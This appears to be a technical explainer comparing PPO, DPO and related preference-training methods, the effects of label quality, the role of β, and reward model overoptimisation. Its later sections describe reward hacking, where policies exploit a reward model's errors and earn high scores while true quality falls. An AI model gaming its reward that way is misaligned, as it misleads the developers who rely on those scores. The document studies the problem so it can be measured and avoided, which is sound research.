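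Finally, the policy has to be able to represent the target. A reward model may learn to penalise false statements, for example, while the policy lacks the knowledge to avoid them. Both methods would then only approximate the target, but PPO would optimise the approximation on responses the policy currently writes, and DPO would optimise it on the labelled pairs.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO and RLHF can both be written as the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence, summed over different responses. DPO learns from real labels on a fixed set of responses, while RLHF learns from the policy's own latest responses, with a reward model's estimates in place of real labels.

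### Fixed data and fresh responses

To test this, He and colleagues trained models with DPO and GRPO on HH-RLHF. As the DPO policy moved further from the reference model, it kept getting better at predicting which response labellers had chosen in pairs it hadn't trained on. But its win rate against the reference model rose only up to a point, then fell. With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together across the range they tested. The experiment supports their account of how DPO fails, but it didn't produce the failure they expected from RLHF, in which errors in the reward model make the policy worse. At small distances from the reference model, DPO had the higher win rate, which fits the idea that real labels are more useful than estimated ones while the policy's responses still resemble those in the data.

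DPO can use preference pairs generated during training instead of a fixed dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an online version in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is labelled as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The optimiser applies the DPO loss to these pairs, and the updated policy generates the next set of responses. This keeps the data on-policy and still needs no critic, but it brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove.

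PPO can train on new responses while using a reward model that has learned only from old ones. Ziegler and colleagues compared this with having labellers keep judging the latest responses and retraining the reward model 19 times during the run. Continued labelling made no difference for cheerful or descriptive writing, which the researchers suggest may be because those tasks needed only about 5,000 labels. For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with continued labelling on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although both versions used 60,000 labels. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.)

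The theoretical reason fresh responses help is coverage, which measures how much can be learned about the target policy from the responses in the data. In the three-response example, the reference model gives the excellent response 10% of the time. If it writes two responses to a prompt, there is an 18% chance that the pair compares the excellent response with one of the others. Once the policy has reached the target for $\beta = 1$, the chance is 45% for a pair it writes. If the reference model gave the excellent response only once in a thousand times, only about 0.2% of its pairs would help show how good that response is.

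Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this improvement can feed on itself. In their version of on-policy DPO, the policy writes a batch of pairs, receives labels, trains on them and then writes the next batch. If the batches are large enough, each update produces a policy whose responses are more informative, and the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor or better every round. If $C$ stands for how poorly the initial policy covers the target, the number of labels needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is roughly

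$$C\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ with on-policy data, and at least }\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ with fixed data in the worst case.}$$

Reducing the error to a tenth of its size can take a hundred times as many labels with fixed data, but only a few more rounds with on-policy data. No algorithm that uses only pairs from the initial policy can avoid the hundredfold increase, because the limit comes from the information in the labels.

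Kim and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the policy can represent the target. Their main result also applies only to policies that are simpler than large neural networks, where training adjusts the weights on a fixed list of features. They found the same advantage for on-policy data in experiments with language models. Another of their results suggests that the policy doesn't have to write every response itself. A sampling method designed to choose informative pairs reached the target in two rounds, regardless of how well the initial policy covered it.

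Faster convergence doesn't help against systematic error. If labellers consistently favour length, on-policy training will arrive at an overly long style sooner.

Thin coverage also makes rewards uncertain, but the standard objective treats a guess of 2 the same as a well-supported score of 2. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that addresses this by adding one term to the DPO loss. When the data are fixed, the term keeps the policy close to another policy that the developer has chosen. When new labels are available, it pushes the policy away from that one to encourage less familiar responses. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) reports that, for fixed data, the method's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of labels if rewards follow a simple linear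 form. This guarantee also requires the dataset to have sufficient coverage, so the method can't make up for missing comparisons.

### The two roles of β in DPO

In the objective, a smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the policy should move further. With PPO, lowering $\beta$ does this without changing the reward term. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies everything inside the loss, and *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that it therefore has two opposing effects.

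One of these is the intended effect. $\beta$ determines how far the probabilities must shift to express a given strength of preference, as in the example with a factor of 22,000. It equals the strength of the KL penalty divided by the random noise in labellers' choices. The usual formula sets that noise to 1, so a developer who tunes $\beta$ is adjusting the penalty and also compensating for the labellers' inconsistency.

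$\beta$ also changes the size of each training step. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logarithms in the DPO loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. This is $\beta/2$ at the start of training, so a tenfold cut in $\beta$ makes the first step ten times smaller. With a fixed learning rate and a limited number of steps, the policy may hardly move, even though the smaller $\beta$ puts its target further away.

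Kruzhilov trained a four-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 at several values of $\beta$, using five random seeds for each. At $\beta = 0.01$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token. At 0.002 it rose to 0.83, as the usual account predicts. But at the smallest value, 0.0005, the policy stayed close to where it had started. The initial steps were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%, which supports the explanation.

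These runs used plain gradient descent, which makes the problem easy to see. The adaptive optimisers that developers normally use adjust their own step sizes, which hides much of the effect, though it reappeared with one of them at very small values of $\beta$. Raising the learning rate can also partly compensate. Developers may not notice the problem from the loss, because it depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by $\Delta$. Two runs can have almost identical loss curves while one policy has moved several times as far from the reference model as the other. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to give the labels more influence can end up reducing their influence. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same best policy but lets developers set the step size separately.

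## Do labels matter more than the optimiser?

If PPO, DPO and GRPO all aim at the same policy, a developer with a limited budget may do better to spend it on good labels than on a cleverer algorithm. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Given the same labels, the main optimisers aim at the same policy.
2. In experiments, changing the optimiser makes little difference.
3. Changing the dataset makes a large difference.
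4. No optimiser can remove a systematic error from the labels it trains on.

The proof that the optimisers share a target assumes conditions that real training doesn't meet, so only experiments can show how much they differ in practice. A large difference in results between preference datasets also may not come from the labels, because researchers who swap one dataset for another usually change the prompts and responses too.

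### Fourteen datasets and two optimisers

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but no preference training. They trained it with DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets separately, then tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks, grouped into factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. The starting model averaged 56.8 across these six categories. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on the dataset.

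The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 prompts and responses from 17 language models. GPT-4 scored each response on several qualities, and the average of those scores determined which response was chosen. Dataset size mattered little. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530, and a Stack Exchange dataset with half a million pairs did slightly worse than either.

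The two lowest averages came from training on votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Training on votes from 2024 cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The safety tests measured how often the model wrote toxic text and whether it refused dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the voters preferred toxic responses. Another likely cause is that LMArena voters strongly disliked refusals, as Movva and colleagues later found.

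Since safety is one of six categories, this drop alone took 5.6 points off the average. Without it, the model would have averaged 57.2 after training on the 2024 votes, slightly above where it started. Excluding both sets of Arena votes shrinks the range across datasets from 9.5 points to 4.8.

The researchers then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same starting model and labelled pairs for both. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The table gives the average scores.

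| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The datasets ranked in the same order under both optimisers, with 6.3 points between the worst and the best. DPO on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO on any of the other four datasets.

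The differences in particular skills were larger than the average difference. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On Nectar, DPO reduced the coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO raised it slightly to 45.6. On the same dataset, DPO scored 68.1 on truthfulness and PPO scored 60.1. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter to someone building a coding assistant.

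PPO can also use unlabelled prompts chosen to suit a particular task. With a large reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, PPO raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. The best accuracy with UltraFeedback's general prompts was 58%.

One result from Ivison and colleagues does not fit well with the view that label quality is what matters. During PPO, the reward model judges responses in place of a labeller, so a better reward model should act like a better labeller. When used to pick the best of 16 responses, a reward model with 70 billion parameters improved the average score by 10.3 points, and one with 13 billion improved it by 5.8. But using the larger model in PPO raised the policy's average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better maths.

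### Newer models and a smaller dataset

Tülu 2 was built on Meta's Llama 2, which is now several generations old. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, repeated the comparison of datasets on newer models with DPO. They compared five open datasets on 14 benchmarks, keeping the training settings fixed for each model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.1 before DPO and between 50.2 and 54.0 after, depending on the dataset. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 56.6 to between 57.0 and 59.6. The benchmarks differ from Ivison and colleagues', so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the choice of dataset again made a difference of several points.

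They also checked the labels with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, it agreed with only 70–80% of them. The exception was a dataset of code, where a missing feature or syntax error makes the worse response easier to spot. Disagreement doesn't prove a label is wrong, because many pairs contain two responses of nearly equal quality. The reward model wasn't fully independent either, since its training data included UltraFeedback.

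Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture from the five datasets. They kept pairs with a clear prompt and a chosen response that the reward model scored fairly highly and above the rejected one. This left too few examples of some tasks, so they added some of those back. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. It still produced higher average scores than TuluDPO on all eight models they tried, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Most of the benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so a judge that favours the same responses as the reward model can't explain all of the improvement.

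Better labels explain only part of this gain. When the researchers left out the check on labels, the Llama model's average fell from 56.0 to 52.9, below the 54.0 it reached with TuluDPO. But when they applied only that check, the average was even lower, at 51.7. Adding a final 3,000 pairs, with reasoning and information-seeking prompts of only average quality, still raised the average from 55.4 to 56.0. The researchers concluded that checking the labels was important but not the main reason for the gain. A good mix of tasks seems to have mattered at least as much.

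### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have published dozens of modifications to DPO, usually with results showing that the new version is better. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions, including the original, in one codebase and on the same data. Li used each version to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model five times and measured its accuracy on GSM8K.

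None of the variants significantly beat plain DPO. The best scored 53.9% against plain DPO's 49.8%, a difference that would normally be statistically significant but doesn't meet the stricter threshold needed for 19 comparisons. The only significant difference was that SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages over the length of each response, scored 11.5 points lower than plain DPO.

This is weaker evidence that the variants are equivalent than it sounds. Scores typically varied by about two points between runs of the same method, and with only five runs per method, such a strict test would usually miss a real improvement of four points. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point, but the data can't rule out a larger effect for the best few variants, especially as Li used each variant's published settings instead of tuning them.

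Switching from DPO's fixed responses to GRPO's fresh ones had a bigger effect. At the same model size, one version of GRPO reached 58.0%, about 9 points above DPO and 3.6 above SFT on correct solutions. But two other versions did much worse than DPO, and one of them scored only 5%, so fresh responses don't guarantee a good result. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the 9-point advantage over DPO shrank to less than 0.1. With a model a third of the size, the best GRPO version was slightly behind DPO. Li didn't run GRPO on the larger models and used no KL penalty in the GRPO runs.

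At 7 billion parameters, the ranking of the other methods reversed. SimPO, which had been last, came first with 85.8%. DPO scored 83.9%, and SFT dropped from first to last with 76.4%. Much of this reversal came from formatting, because the main scores count an answer only if it is in the expected format. Under Li's more lenient scoring, SimPO's result falls to about 81% and SFT's rises to about 80%, so their 9-point gap nearly disappears.

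Li studied one family of models, mostly on school mathematics, and never varied label quality. The study is evidence that changing DPO's loss usually brings little benefit, but it can't show that changing the labels would bring more.

Poor settings can also make two optimisers look more different than they are. Devanathan and colleagues compared DPO with IPO, a variant intended to avoid fitting the labels too closely. They trained models on about 5,000 pairs labelled by people and scored them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks responses out of ten. With $\beta$ at its usual value of 0.1, DPO scored 6.72 and IPO 5.48. Tuning $\beta$ for each method raised the scores to 7.18 and 7.11, which removed nearly all of the gap. The model had scored 6.75 before any preference training, so the human labels seemed useless before tuning but clearly improved the model after it.

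### Good responses or correct judgements?

Suppose a developer can afford either better responses or more careful labelling of the existing ones. Two papers seem to give opposite advice.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. For a given prompt, let $\pi_c(y)$ be how often response $y$ appears among the chosen responses and $\pi_r(y)$ how often it appears among the rejected ones. They prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

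$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The proof doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are drawn independently. The label "A over B" then appears in proportion to $\pi_c(A)\,\pi_r(B)$, and the opposite label in proportion to $\pi_c(B)\,\pi_r(A)$. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy's implied odds of A over B equal the ratio of the first product to the second, and the formula gives those odds.

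In the earlier example, the reference model gives a vague response 60% of the time, an adequate one 30% and an excellent one 10%. If the rejected responses come from that model and $\beta = 1$, the reference and rejected probabilities cancel, so the trained policy copies the mix of chosen responses. If the chosen responses are 20% vague, 30% adequate and 50% excellent, the policy's responses will be too. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become.

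That limit is looser at the smaller values of $\beta$ that developers normally use. At $\beta = 0.5$, under the formula, the policy gives the excellent response 87% of the time, so its responses are better on average than the chosen ones. But a response that never appears among the chosen responses still has a probability of zero.

Rejected responses matter less in this account. If a kind of response is rare among the chosen responses and common among the rejected ones, the ratio is already close to zero, so making such responses even more common there changes little.

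The independence assumption is strong, because when a labeller compares two responses, choosing one means rejecting the other. If A and B are the only responses and A wins 73% of the time, A makes up 73% of the chosen responses and 27% of the rejected ones. The formula then implies a score difference of about 2, twice the correct Bradley–Terry value. The assumption fits ordinary comparisons less well than it fits datasets that pair good responses from one source with weaker ones from another.

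Pan and colleagues' experiments don't depend on this assumption. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on different pairings and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare its responses with another model's and adjusts for length. On UltraFeedback prompts, replacing a low-ranked chosen response with the best one raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected response was always the worst. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

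Training only on the best responses, by ordinary imitation, raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%. DPO reached 37.6% when it used those same responses as the chosen ones and responses from the current policy as the rejected ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating good responses, which doesn't require a comparison once someone has identified them.

Ivison and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a test on UltraFeedback. They divided the models that had written its responses into strong, middling and weak groups, then built a dataset of 10,000 prompts from each group. The models trained on these datasets averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. Responses from stronger models brought no benefit, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4's judgements about which response was better mattered more. But they inferred this by elimination, because the test never varied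 the judgements.

The results partly conflict, because Pan and colleagues' account predicts that the strong group should have done best. One possible reason it didn't is that the models in the strong group were close in quality, so the chosen and rejected responses differed less. Pan and colleagues also ranked individual responses, while Ivison and colleagues grouped whole models, and a weak model can still write a good response to an easy prompt. The choice of test also matters, since improving the chosen responses raised Pan and colleagues' AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points but GSM8K accuracy by only about 1.

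The advice conflicts less than the results do. The label determines which of the existing responses is chosen. If a labeller picks the worse response in a pair, the average quality of the chosen responses falls, and the formula moves the policy towards the response that should have been rejected. Pan and colleagues did not see this because their chosen response always had the higher reward model score. Correct labels give a dataset good chosen responses if each pair contains at least one good response, but if both are poor, even perfect labels leave the policy with little worth imitating.

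### Changing only the labels

A fairer test of label quality keeps the prompts and responses fixed. In the best-known negative result, *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan and colleagues report no link between the quality of preference data and the trained model's performance. They base this conclusion on their small dataset of 5,240 pairs, where reversing three-quarters of the labels barely changed the score.

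The paper's appendix contains a much larger experiment with the opposite result. On UltraFeedback, the model's MT-Bench score fell every time the researchers reversed more labels.

| Labels reversed | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.23 |
| 5% | 6.87 |
| 25% | 6.69 |
| 50% | 6.40 |
| 75% | 5.93 |

The model had scored 6.75 before training, so reversing a quarter of the labels was enough to remove the benefit. Training on three-quarters of the data with correct labels gave 7.42, higher than training on all of it, so the size of each individual drop is uncertain. Random variation of around 0.2 could explain that result, but not a total fall of 1.3. The harm at low error rates is also greater than Gao and colleagues found in their experiments with simulated labellers. The policy got worse when half of the labels were reversed, although in theory it should not have changed. This suggests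 that training on contradictory labels is itself somewhat harmful.

Deliberately reversed labels are a crude substitute for the mistakes in real datasets. Djuhera and colleagues came closer to testing those mistakes by removing the pairs whose labels disagreed with their reward model's scores, and changing nothing else in the dataset. The improvement was impressively consistent. The average score rose by about 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten combinations of five datasets and two models, even though the filtered datasets were usually 20–30% smaller. Some of the improvement may have come from removing uninformative pairs, such as near-ties.

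Ivison and colleagues also compared two ways of labelling UltraFeedback. They trained once with labels from GPT-4's single overall score for each response and once with labels from the average of its scores for separate qualities. The second method raised the average benchmark score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain of 0.7, which is the same as PPO's average advantage over DPO in the same study.

### An optimiser that halved the damage

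No optimiser can identify mistaken preferences from the labels alone, but training also starts from a reference model, which can limit the damage they do. Among the datasets in these studies, only the 2023 Arena votes show this clearly. Training Tülu 2 on them cut its safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO, about half the loss. PPO still achieved most of the improvement in instruction-following, 5.5 points compared with DPO's 6.6. On the other four datasets, the two optimisers' safety scores differed by less than one point, so PPO's average advantage in safety comes entirely from the Arena votes.

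Ivison and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the reward model learned the voters' dislike of refusals only weakly, or perhaps PPO's KL penalty kept the policy closer to a reference model that already handled dangerous requests well. If the second explanation is right, the protection depends on the quality of the reference model, because a KL penalty would equally preserve its faults. The result comes from one dataset and one starting model, but it shows that the optimiser can strongly affect how much of an unwanted preference the policy learns, even if it can't remove the preference altogether.

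### The version of the claim that survives

The evidence suggests that the choice of preference data usually affects average performance more than the choice between PPO and DPO, or among versions of DPO, as long as each method is properly tuned. For this claim, "data" has to include the prompts and responses as well as the labels. The evidence covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters.

It is much less clear that accurate labels alone matter more than the optimiser. Djuhera and colleagues gained 0.5 to 1.5 points by removing disputed labels, and Ivison and colleagues gained 0.7 points by switching from DPO to PPO. These effects are similar in size, and the benchmarks differ too much to rank them. Label accuracy clearly matters more when errors are common, since reversing a quarter of UltraFeedback's labels eliminated the whole benefit of training on it.

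Training on fresh responses is an important exception. It gave Li's small model a 9-point advantage in school maths, a larger gain than most dataset changes produced in the other studies. Whether this counts as an effect of the optimiser is partly a matter of definition, because it also changes the responses the policy learns from. Pan and colleagues got some of the same benefit without changing the optimiser. When they replaced a tenth of their DPO data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself, the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

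## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

Training on fresh responses also gives the policy more chances to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. Overoptimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert, in slides for a course on RLHF, says that the training reward typically keeps climbing, so the run looks healthy, but results on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

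Overoptimisation can happen without ordinary overfitting, in which a model predicts poorly on new examples from the same source as its training data. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives the top score to one kind of bad response, which makes up one in a thousand of the policy's responses. It will still rank at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But if a developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that it will be bad. With 5,000 samples, the chance is over 99%.

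This can happen even when the labels are correct, if the reward model was trained on too few examples of a rare kind of response to score it properly. A labelling error, such as a bias towards length, is in the data from the start. *Reward hacking* is a broader term than overoptimisation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses it for any behaviour that earns reward in a way the developer would not endorse, and reserves "overoptimisation" for a measurable decline under a better evaluation.

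### The decline in the 2020 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured such a decline. They trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had human labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but the labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

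The project's reward models were good at judging ordinary summaries. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the final 6.7-billion-parameter version scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When labellers improved a summary with small edits, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). These tests used a later version than the overoptimised one, but they show that good results on such checks are little evidence of how well a reward model judges text that only heavy training produces.

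A measure can also become less informative as the policy improves. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models. Agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing these curves precisely with human judgements would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no errors relative to its scores. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised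 responses against the smaller models and scored those responses with the gold model.

They tried two methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. It doesn't change the policy, but the selected responses still follow a different distribution, with a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ from the original. The other method was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score fitted these curves:

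$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the height, but that is the distance at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\ln d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d$.

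With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. The gain is 1.25 at that point and falls only to 1.16 when choosing among 60,000 responses. A developer could easily miss such a slow decline.

For reinforcement learning, suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The peak is then at $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of 55, with a gain of 1.48. If $\beta$ were a tenth smaller, the peak would be at a divergence of 106, with a gain of 1.86. A small improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

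The two methods aren't comparable at the same KL divergence, because PPO moves much further from the starting policy to get the same improvement. They looked more alike when compared by the small reward model's score instead, and PPO reached a higher peak.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in a reward model's scores makes optimisation less effective but can't explain the decline in true quality. Suppose that the errors are independent of true quality and that both follow bell curves of the same width. Responses with very high scores will then tend to be good and also have errors that raise their scores. On average, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so more optimisation still helps.

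Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer responses were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer responses higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The top response of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The small reward model scored it much higher than the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. The top response of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Results for individual questions are noisier than averages, but this one also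 shows that the gold model doesn't score riddles perfectly.

### How labels and model size move the peak

Larger reward models raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell steadily as size increased, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

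More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely did better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 labels four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 did. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the number of labels matters.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a theoretical model in which the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of labels and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Beyond $K \approx \ln M$, the labels don't contain enough information to make further optimisation worthwhile. The logarithm comes from treating the problem as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement requires many more draws.

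The paper tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 labels. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak reward, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest reward models. If the peak is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 labels raises it by only about a quarter. Ten times as many labels would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so it is still unknown whether the formula holds when training changes the policy itself.

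### Why accuracy isn't enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of labelled pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores, which reinforcement learning uses to determine how to change the policy. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, training will be very slow even if the responses are ranked perfectly. The researchers call the spread of these scores the reward variance, and prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of that variance.

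In their experiments, the researchers used a strong reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its labels. They trained these on UltraFeedback's responses, the policy's own responses, or a mixture of the two. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the models on a common scale before measuring the variance.

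| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 76% | 59% | 0.31 |
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 63% | 66% | 0.63 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved in true quality much more slowly when trained against the squeezed reward than against less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner under the learned models and could decline. Across all the reward models, the improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance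 and accuracy. These figures are rough because there were only seven reward models, including the artificial one.

A reward model's accuracy on responses the policy didn't write can also be misleading. The model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate of the learned models on those pairs, but did much worse on the policy's own responses. Models with this pattern did little to improve the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

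Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. In tests with publicly available reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. Best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for it.

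### What benchmark scores predict

This difference between selecting responses and training on them also appears in benchmark results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well each model chose the best of 16 responses on other tasks.

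Reward models' benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of PPO. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train an eight-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 3 SFT, which averaged 54.1 on their tests before preference training. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about as good as a version trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. Ivison and colleagues had likewise found that their larger reward model brought little benefit in PPO.

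Some top-scoring reward models did badly in training because they came from a different line of models than the policy. One built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for the Tülu policy, although both descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

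The original RewardBench benchmark may have been misleading for comparing leading reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among these models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after RLHF.

### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but a policy trained with it can still get worse while its loss improves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

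With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well. Weakly constrained policies often did best only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest (6.9 billion) was more robust. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

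Part of the explanation is that DPO's loss does not determine the probability of unlabelled responses, as in the earlier example of a third response that no labeller had seen. Contradictory labels can have the same effect. If one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model gives both equally often, the loss is just as low when the policy almost never gives either as when it gives each half the time. The researchers also saw probability move to unseen sequences in a small artificial task.

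Over-optimisation was hard to detect from the usual training statistics. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implied rewards was clearly related to the policy's win rate.

### Can a KL penalty prevent the fall?

A developer can stop training early or strengthen the KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues found that the two have much the same effect. They trained policies with several penalty strengths, and at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty raised the small reward model's score at that distance without measurably improving quality. Its only useful effect was to make the policy settle sooner.

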